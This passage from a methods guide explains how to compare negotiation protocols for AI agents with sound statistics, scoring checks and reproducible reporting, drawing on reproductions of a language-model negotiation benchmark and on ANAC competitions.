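This gives a standard error of 0.0080 for one repeat, 0.0057 for five and 0.0052 for 20. It cannot fall below 0.0050 without more scenarios, so most of the benefit comes from the first few repeats. If the team treated the 1,280 pairs of sessions as independent, it would calculate a standard error of 0.0018 and greatly overstate its certainty.

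Miller found that the standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage was three times as large when he accounted for the shared passages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing in which the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations were 40% to 60% too small.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate their combined intervals as if two runs of 100 tasks were 200 separate tasks. This does little harm when the set-ups are equivalent, because chance differences do not recur on the same tasks. When the protocols really differ, the interval could be too narrow, so it would be safer to average each task's results across the two runs before calculating it.

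Agents that talk to each other need particular care. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had groups of eight copies of one model discuss a budget for 30 rounds, then answer an unrelated personality questionnaire. Their answers shifted more than those of copies that received the same instructions but did not talk. About three-quarters of that extra shift also appeared when agents wrote only to themselves, and the rest could be chance, so a long history may matter more than interaction with other agents.

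Agents in the same group can resemble each other. In the most strongly affected condition, the correlation within groups was 0.129. The standard correction for groups of eight is 1 + 7 × 0.129 = 1.9, so eight agents provided about as much information as four independent ones. The correction was smaller in other conditions, but Zheng and colleagues still recommend counting each group as a single result.

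Very small experiments are almost useless for testing whether two protocols differ. Suppose a team runs three groups under protocol P and three under protocol Q. The six groups can be divided into two sets of three in 20 ways. Even if every group under P beats every group under Q, two of the 20 divisions are that extreme, so a two-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 0.10.

Agents that learn raise the same issue. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) counts 12 independent units in its main comparisons, one for each matched set of training runs, regardless of how many games the trained agents then play. For a study that compares several models, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) defines the experimental unit as the model, not the individual response. Likewise, a protocol comparison that uses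 three language models has a sample of three for any claim about language models in general, even if it includes 10,000 sessions.

### Same scenarios, both roles, new seeds

Every protocol should run on every scenario, with the same agents and preferences. Some scenarios allow much better deals than others. Pairing two protocols' results by scenario removes that variation from the comparison because it affects both equally.

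Within each scenario, the agents should swap roles. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 language models as buyers and sellers, and 12 of them gained a larger share of the surplus as sellers. If a model sells under protocol P and buys under Q, an experimenter could mistake the seller's advantage for an effect of P. *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* (2022) describes the usual remedy, in which each agent plays both roles in every domain.

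Experimenters also need to vary which side opens, because this can affect the result. In the five-contract example, two MiCRO agents reached a sum of 1.2 when the buyer opened and 1.3 when the supplier did. If the protocol lets either side open, two role assignments and two possible openers make four sessions for each scenario. These sessions are not independent, so the experimenter averages them into one score per protocol.

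Agents that use a random number generator should then repeat all of this with new *seeds*, the numbers that determine their random choices. A hosted language model may not accept a seed, but a fresh run serves the same purpose. Sessions of the competing protocols should alternate, because if one runs on Monday and the other on Friday, a change to the hosted model on Wednesday will look like a difference between the protocols.

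### A worked example

The team with the supply contracts has 96 scenarios for development and 64 held back. It wants to know whether protocol P produces a higher sum of utilities than Q. It starts with a pilot on eight development scenarios and averages each score over roles and openers.

| Scenario | P | Q | Difference | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.20 | +0.12 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.88 | +0.07 | 4 |
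| 3 | 1.41 | 1.43 | −0.02 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.01 | +0.09 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.73 | +0.05 | 3 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 1.10 | +0.15 | 8 |
| 7 | 1.02 | 1.06 | −0.04 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.37 | 1.29 | +0.08 | 5 |

**Sample size.** The differences have a standard deviation of 0.065. The team decides that an advantage below 0.03 would not be worth the trouble of switching protocols. For a paired comparison, Miller's formula reduces to

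n = 7.84 × (standard deviation)² ÷ (smallest difference of interest)²

The constant 7.84 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of the chosen size. The number of scenarios needed is 7.84 × 0.065² ÷ 0.03² ≈ 37.

Eight scenarios give only a rough estimate of variation. The true standard deviation could plausibly be as high as 0.13, in which case the team would need about 150 scenarios. If it uses all 64 held-back scenarios, it can expect to detect a difference of 0.023 in the favourable case and 0.046 in the unfavourable one. The team writes this down before the main run and does not add scenarios later if the result is nearly significant.

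**Paired test.** The main test, the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, uses the held-back scenarios, but the pilot is small enough to show how it works. The test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the negative ones. In the pilot, the sum is 1 + 2 = 3. If neither protocol were better, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so all 2⁸ = 256 patterns of signs would be equally likely. Five patterns give a sum of 3 or less, and five more are just as extreme in the other direction, so the p-value is 10/256, or 0.039.

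De Avila-Armenta and colleagues chose the Wilcoxon test for their freight market because profits and margins had skewed distributions, which it handles better than tests that assume a bell curve. They paired the strategies' results from the same simulated day.

**Interval.** P's average advantage is 0.0625, with a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.12. P is probably better, but its advantage could still be too small to matter. Without pairing, the same 16 scores would give an interval of −0.18 to 0.30, which is too wide to show which protocol is better. If the results are lopsided, the team can use a *bootstrap* interval instead. The team draws scenarios at random from its own results, allowing repeats, until it has as many as it started with, then calculates their average advantage. It repeats this several thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

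An interval that includes 0 does not prove that two protocols are equally good. The team should claim that they are equivalent for practical purposes only if the whole interval lies between −0.03 and +0.03.

Suppose the team compares protocol P with four rivals. Even if all five protocols were equally good, four independent tests would have a 19% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The *Holm-Bonferroni* procedure controls this risk. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that becomes less strict at each step, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its limit.

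| P compared with | p-value | Limit | Difference established? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.004 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| S | 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Yes |
| T | 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | No |
| Q | 0.039 | Not reached | No |

The comparison with Q fails even though its p-value is below 0.05. A plain Bonferroni correction would apply a threshold of 0.0125 to every comparison, and only R would pass. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that runs every pairwise comparison before applying the correction, so a user cannot quietly leave some out.

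Testing several outcomes requires a correction for multiple comparisons, just as comparing several protocols does. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* corrected for five outcomes, including both sides' utilities and the number of rounds. A team that has named one primary measure can test only that measure and report the others descriptively.

A stricter significance threshold requires more scenarios. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues made 36 comparisons in each group of tests, so the smallest p-value had to be below 0.05/36, or 0.0014. With ten scenarios, the p-value from a Wilcoxon test cannot go below about 0.002, even if one protocol wins all ten. The supply-contract team has the same problem because it held back only four scenarios of each of its 16 types, so the p-value for any one type cannot go below 0.125. It should report the averages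 by type without claiming to have tested them.

Correction does not replace a second run. The 18-point gap in the shop experiment remained significant after correction but disappeared when the experiment was repeated. For a high-stakes decision, the team should repeat the whole comparison on another day and report both runs, regardless of which looks better.

### Measuring only where coordination could act

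A coordination mechanism often has no chance to affect the result. In the shop experiment, a warning could help only on the second attempt at a task, and only if the first had failed. Across all 100 second attempts in the first run, each of the three set-ups solved 54%. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy therefore also looked at the *coordination-active* cases, the tasks that both set-ups being compared had failed on the first attempt.

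| Comparison | Tasks both failed at first | Solved on second attempt | Solved by only one set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull and intercept | 29 | 28% and 28% | 5 and 5 |
| Pull and no coordination | 28 | 14% and 29% | 2 and 6 |
| Intercept and no coordination | 35 | 20% and 34% | 6 and 11 |

The warnings may even have done harm, but we can't tell from these results. A paired test uses only the tasks that one set-up solved and the other failed, and comparing pull with no coordination leaves eight of those. The difference is significant only if the same set-up solved all eight, since a seven-to-one split has a p-value of 0.07.

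Restricting the sample can still save runs, because inactive cases dilute the effect. If warnings raise success by 15 points on the 30% of tasks where they can have an effect, the gain over all tasks is only 4.5 points. The researchers estimate that a paired test needs 110 tasks to detect a 15-point gain and 1,003 to detect a 5-point gain. Finding 110 active cases would take about 370 tasks, roughly a third as many as the unrestricted test needs. But τ²-bench has only 114 public shop tasks, so a team would have to run them several times and account for the repeats.

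The condition for including a run in the comparison must depend only on what happened before the mechanism being tested could act. Suppose two negotiation protocols have identical rules until round 10, when one of them brings in a mediator. The experimenter can fairly compare the scenarios in which neither protocol had produced a deal by then. Counting only sessions in which the agents accepted the mediator's proposal would be unfair, because mediation worked in all of those sessions. The report should also give the overall result, since a mediator that helps in one negotiation out of 50 may not be worth adding.

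### An earlier attempt at a standard

In 2022, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues proposed common rules for much of this in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, where teams of agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* reviewed 75 papers and found that about a third gave no measure of uncertainty. Many also did not report how often the trained agents were tested. On one map of the video game StarCraft, papers reported very different results for the same algorithm, QMIX, even when the game version and training time matched.

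They also showed that the choice of problems could change the result of a comparison. Using the original data from a comparison on 14 StarCraft maps, they confirmed that QMIX beat another algorithm, VDN. They then kept only six maps, two from each difficulty level, which was a common selection in the literature. QMIX's advantage disappeared, and VDN seemed to learn faster.

Their protocol prescribes ten independent training runs for each algorithm, with 32 test games after every 10,000 steps of training and 320 for the best version found. Researchers give every algorithm the same tuning budget, publish the raw data, and summarise results across tasks by the *interquartile mean*, with bootstrap intervals. This mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, which limits the influence of extreme scores. It would be a bad main measure for negotiation, because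 if a negotiation protocol failed to produce a deal in a fifth of its scenarios, the mean could leave out every failure.

It is hard to tell how many researchers adopted the protocol. Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, examined 29 papers from April to December 2022. The share that stated the number of test runs had fallen from 75% in 2021 to 63%. They also give 33.8% and 31% as the shares that reported a measure of spread, but in the 2022 review 33.8% is the share that reported none. The protocol appeared only in September 2022, so most of these papers could not have used it.

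Later studies found that the problems had continued, though they did not count how many papers followed the protocol. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (2024), which covers agents that learn from recorded data, found that simple baselines beat supposedly leading algorithms in most cases. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that leading methods could do worse than standard ones, and concluded that evaluation in the field still lacked "systematic diversity and reliability".

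## Checking the scoring code and publishing the comparison

Repeating an experiment doesn't correct a fault in the scoring program, because the program makes the same mistake in every run. Two groups at the University of Amsterdam found several such faults when they separately reproduced Abdelnabi and colleagues' 2024 negotiation benchmark for language models.

The benchmark uses "scoreable games", a format that teachers developed to train human negotiators. In the base game, the six-party construction negotiation mentioned earlier, the parties must settle five issues about a sports complex, such as how much to pay neighbouring cities. Each issue has three to five options, making 720 possible deals. Each party has private scores for the options and a minimum total score it needs. A company called SportCo opens with a fixed proposal, the parties make further proposals over 24 rounds, and SportCo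 then proposes the final deal. The deal succeeds if at least five parties, including SportCo and another party with a veto, reach their minimums.

### What the reproductions found

In their February 2026 reproduction, Carrasco Pollo and colleagues traced most of the leaks in their runs to the formatting fault described earlier, which exposed an agent's private notes when its reply lacked a marker. GPT-4, the main model in the original study, followed the format, but smaller models often did not. Repairing the original code reduced Llama-3-8B's leak rate from 69% to 0%.

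Other faults made a run more likely to count as a success. The evaluation script lowered SportCo's minimum by 10 points in every run, although the agents' instructions mentioned only a 10-point bonus for a unanimous deal. If SportCo's last message contained no readable deal, the script treated SportCo's most recent readable proposal as the final one. The original paper also said a deal had to exceed each minimum, but the code accepted a deal that only equalled it.

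Even the number of acceptable deals is in doubt. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues counted 55 in the base game. In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025), García, Hájková and colleagues counted 77 after correcting what they describe as a bug in the code that analyses the games. A program can quickly check all 720 deals, so two teams that apply the same rule to the same scores should get the same number.

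The ranking of models also changed from game to game. This table shows the percentage of successful runs out of 20 for each model in each game. The last column shows the results of a script that uses no language model. In the script, each party in turn goes through the issues in random order and improves the previous deal for itself until the deal meets its minimum.

| Game | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B | Script |
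|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 55 | 80 | 85 | 63 |
| Base, reworded | 55 | 60 | 95 | not reported |
| Game 1 | 35 | 25 | 80 | 79 |
| Game 2 | 15 | 40 | 30 | 68 |
| Game 3 | 55 | 0 | 80 | 83 |

With 20 runs, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so Mistral-Small's lead over Qwen in Game 2 could be due to chance. Mistral-Small's fall from 80% in the base game to 0% in Game 3 is too large to be chance. The script beat all three models in Game 2 and did about as well as the best of them in Games 1 and 3, so it is a useful baseline for testing claims that a model negotiates well.

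The choice of prompt also affected the results. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tested prompts with all 16 combinations of four reasoning steps, such as thinking about what the other parties want. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%, while Qwen's stayed between 80% and 95%. The gap between the two models could therefore be 30 or 85 percentage points, depending on the prompt.

The reproduction confirmed some of the original claims. Lower minimums and fewer parties made agreement easier, so users can adjust the difficulty. Agents told to be greedy kept higher scores for themselves, and agents targeted by an adversary scored lower. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also accept the claim that such behaviour harms the group, but their results are mixed. When every agent was greedy, Qwen's success rate fell from 85% to 15%. But when one agent was told to sabotage the deal without targeting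 a particular agent, GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 55% to 90%.

They rejected the claim that the benchmark allows an objective comparison of models, and found little evidence that its games were diverse. The original prompt for generating new games produced a construction project in all ten attempts. They did not think the coding faults invalidated the original results, though the faults could mislead people who test weaker models.

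García and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They had SportCo propose a final deal without hearing from anyone else. GPT-4o mini succeeded in nine of ten runs this way, compared with eight of ten when all six parties negotiated. SportCo can guess much of what the other parties want from the public description of the game, such as that the Environmental League will oppose permanent ecological damage. The other parties also don't vote. The software accepts a deal for each party whose minimum it meets, so they can influence the outcome only by persuading SportCo. Ten runs are too few to show that talking never helps, but a negotiation test should be hard to pass without communication between the parties.

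### Checks to run before the experiment

A team can catch most of these faults without calling a language model. It can start by writing short transcripts by hand, working out the correct scores on paper, and running the transcripts through the same software that scores the real sessions. The transcripts below use the earlier five-contract example, and a session counts as a success if the buyer gets at least 0.5 and the supplier at least 0.4.

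| How the transcript ends | Correct result | Fault it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents accept B | Success: buyer 0.7, supplier 0.6, sum 1.3 | Wrong formula, or utilities assigned to the wrong agent |
| Both accept C | Success: the buyer gets exactly 0.5 | "More than" where the rule is "at least" |
| Both accept E | Failure: the buyer gets only 0.4 | Code that lowers the buyer's minimum by 0.1 |
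| The buyer offers C, but its final message is unreadable | No deal, logged as malformed | An earlier offer counted as the final deal |
| The supplier's reply lacks the marker around its public answer | Malformed, and the buyer sees none of the notes | Leaks caused by formatting |
| The supplier walks away | No deal: 0.1 each, sum 0.2 | Failed sessions left out or scored as 0 |

The second check is to run a random agent and a perfect one. In the base game, an agent that picks one of the 720 deals at random should succeed 55/720 = 7.6% of the time. If García and colleagues' count is right, the figure is 77/720 = 10.7%. With 10,000 random picks, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, so the test would show which rule the scoring code applies. A perfect agent that sees all the scores and picks an acceptable deal should succeed every time. If it doesn't, either the software is misreading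 its messages or the scoring rule differs from the published one. Both agents should send their choices in the format that the language models will use, so that the test also covers how the software reads messages.

A third agent should propose a deal using only the public instructions, as SportCo did in García and colleagues' test. If this agent does as well as agents that negotiate, the team needs harder scenarios or less revealing descriptions.

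The team should also log malformed messages separately from failed bargaining. In García and colleagues' tests, one small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, wrote the word "ANSWER" between asterisks instead of using the required marker, and 60% of its runs ended without a deal that the software could read. That figure reflects a problem with following instructions and doesn't measure how well the model bargains.

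Dropping such runs causes a different problem, because the success rate then covers only the runs that weren't stopped. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues' repaired software accepts replies with small formatting errors, but it stops a run if it can't find a public answer and leaves that run out of the success rate. This table also gives the success rate over all 20 runs.

| Model | Success, original code | Runs completed after the repair | Success, completed runs | Success, all 20 runs |
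|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 18 | 44% | 40% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10% | 20 | 35% | 35% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 30% | 15 | 27% | 20% |
| Llama-2-13B | 30% | 12 | 8% | 5% |

The researchers suggest that agreement became rarer because agents could no longer read each other's notes. But two of the six models they retested, including Phi-3.5-mini, did better after the repair. With so few runs, all of these changes could be due to chance.

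A report should give the success rate over all runs, which is what users can expect from the system, and the rate over completed runs, which is closer to a measure of bargaining. If a protocol's more complicated message format causes its agents to make more formatting errors, those errors are a real drawback of the protocol. The team should apply the same tolerance for small errors to every protocol and keep private notes in a separate field that the software never sends.

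### What to publish

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues could not find the code for the original study's scripted baseline, and the paper didn't define the order in which parties considered the issues. They wrote their own script, which succeeded in 63% of base games, compared with 37% for the original. They also had to write their own prompts for the reasoning steps. Where their results differ from the original study's, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from these substitutions.

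To avoid this, a team should publish everything that another team would need to run the comparison again:

| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | Every contract or the rule that generates them, with all utilities and reservation values |
| Protocol rules | Who may send what and when, who votes, and what happens at the deadline |
| Agent code | Every agent, including the baselines |
| Model versions | Exact version, sampling settings and any compression |
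| Prompts | The full text that each agent received under each protocol |
| Budgets | Limits on rounds, time and tokens, and the amounts used |
| Seeds | One for each session, or a note that the model accepts none |
| Transcripts | Every message, including private notes and malformed replies |
| Scoring code | The version that produced the results, with the hand-made transcripts |

A published comparison needs to report how each model was run as well as its name. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues stored Qwen2.5-72B's parameters as 4-bit numbers to fit the model on their hardware, which can change its answers.

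Transcripts are the most valuable item if someone later finds a scoring fault. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues' experiments took 422 hours, but anyone with the transcripts could correct a minimum that was 10 points too low and recount the results within minutes.

### A one-page report form

The form below reports the invented comparison of protocols X and Y from the earlier sections, with a few details added.

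| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | X produces a higher average sum of utilities than Y |
| Result that would refute it | An equal or higher average for Y |
| Scenario | The five-contract example, version 1.0 |
| Agents | The same buyer and supplier programs in every session; the buyer opens |
| Information | Each agent knows only its own utilities |
| Budget | 40 rounds per session; computing time not recorded |
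| Runs | 10 sessions per protocol, seeds 1 to 10 |
| Scoring of failures | Reservation value, 0.1 for each agent |
| **Primary result** | **X 1.20, Y 0.97; difference 0.23, 95% interval −0.15 to 0.61** |
| Buyer's average utility | X 0.50, Y 0.52 |
| Supplier's average utility | X 0.70, Y 0.45 |
| Sessions with a deal | X 10, Y 7 |
| Reasons for no deal | Y: deadline 3, walked away 0, malformed 0 |
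| Rounds | Median: X 20, Y 8. Total: X 200, Y 176 |
| Scoring checks | All six hand-made transcripts correct; random contract 1.12, best contract 1.30 |
| Files | Scenario, rules, agent code, transcripts and scoring code, all version 1.0; no language models or prompts |
| Conclusion | X scored higher, but the claim is not established |

X's average is well above Y's, but the interval includes 0. Ten sessions are too few to show how often Y fails. More sessions would narrow the interval, but only for this one scenario. The form also shows that the team forgot to measure computing time, so readers can't compare how much computation the protocols need.

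### Keeping a shared benchmark usable

A shared benchmark needs continuing work, whereas a single comparison is finished once it has been properly published. Marsa-Maestre and colleagues tried to provide a shared benchmark with Negowiki, the public repository they built for their negotiation handbook. Researchers could search it for scenarios with particular properties, read why each scenario existed, and download the scenario with code that calculated the utility of any contract. They could also upload their own experimental results, and the site would calculate the agents' utilities, the social welfare, the fairness of the deals and their distance from the Pareto frontier. Because the site scored every team's results with the same code, it could have prevented many of the discrepancies in the scoreable-games studies.

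In 2014, Marsa-Maestre and colleagues planned to add more scenarios to Negowiki, classify them and search the accumulated results for patterns. It is unclear what happened to the site afterwards. The MIT research page of Mark Klein, one of its creators, describes simulated negotiations on thousands of generated scenarios to learn which methods suit which problems, but doesn't mention Negowiki. This is weak evidence that the repository fell out of use. Several European and US research grants supported the work, and such grants usually end with their projects, so upkeep may have been a problem.

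ANAC has moved from GENIUS, the software behind its early competitions, to a newer platform called NegMAS. Both main leagues ran on NegMAS in 2025, and ANAC's rules for its 2026 human-agent league state that all of that year's leagues did. The GENIUS home page still says that ANAC uses GENIUS. It also still offers the software for download and recommends Java 1.8, a version from 2014.

The older agents remain usable because the NegMAS developers wrote a bridge, a separate program that lets GENIUS agents negotiate on the new platform. According to NegMAS's *Integrating with Genius*, GENIUS has hundreds of strategies for alternating offers and SAOP but few for any other protocol. The collection is therefore much more useful for comparing strategies than protocols.

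ANAC itself is still active. It announced the winners of its 2026 leagues in August and is preparing its 18th edition, in Kyoto in 2027. Its stated aims include collecting a benchmark of scenarios, protocols and strategies, and it publishes its agents' code. In November 2026, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues called ANAC's domains and yearly rankings the closest thing automated negotiation has to a shared benchmark.

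Benchmark maintainers should give every change to a scenario or scoring rule a new version number and keep the old versions available. *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* explains that the supply-chain league kept its 2024 rules in 2025, so the previous year's agents could compete again. Since 2020, every finalist had been able to beat the previous year's winner. But in 2025, the 2024 winner of one track still had the highest score, and only one agent beat the 2024 winner of the other. If the organisers had changed the rules, nobody could have told whether the new agents were better.

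Some test problems should stay hidden, because designers can tune agents to published ones and language models may have seen them in training. ANAC's 2026 human-agent league gave entrants example scenarios but allowed the evaluation to use different ones. A maintainer can publish each hidden set after retiring it, so others can check the earlier results.

Solved problems should stop counting towards rankings, and the base scoreable game is nearly solved. In Carrasco Pollo and colleagues' runs, two DeepSeek models from early 2025 succeeded 90% and 95% of the time, though they satisfied all six parties only 65% and 55% of the time. The maintainer could keep the five-party version to test whether new software works, and rank models by the unanimous version until that is solved too.

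A benchmark needs a maintainer to fix faults, rescore old transcripts after each fix, write new hidden problems and move the software to a new platform when the old one becomes outdated. ANAC has organisers for each league, a yearly deadline and sponsors, which have included the Dutch Research Council and a laboratory run with the electronics company NEC. A group that starts a new benchmark should budget for a named maintainer beyond the first grant, and deposit a copy of the scenarios, transcripts and scoring code in a permanent archive in case the money runs out.
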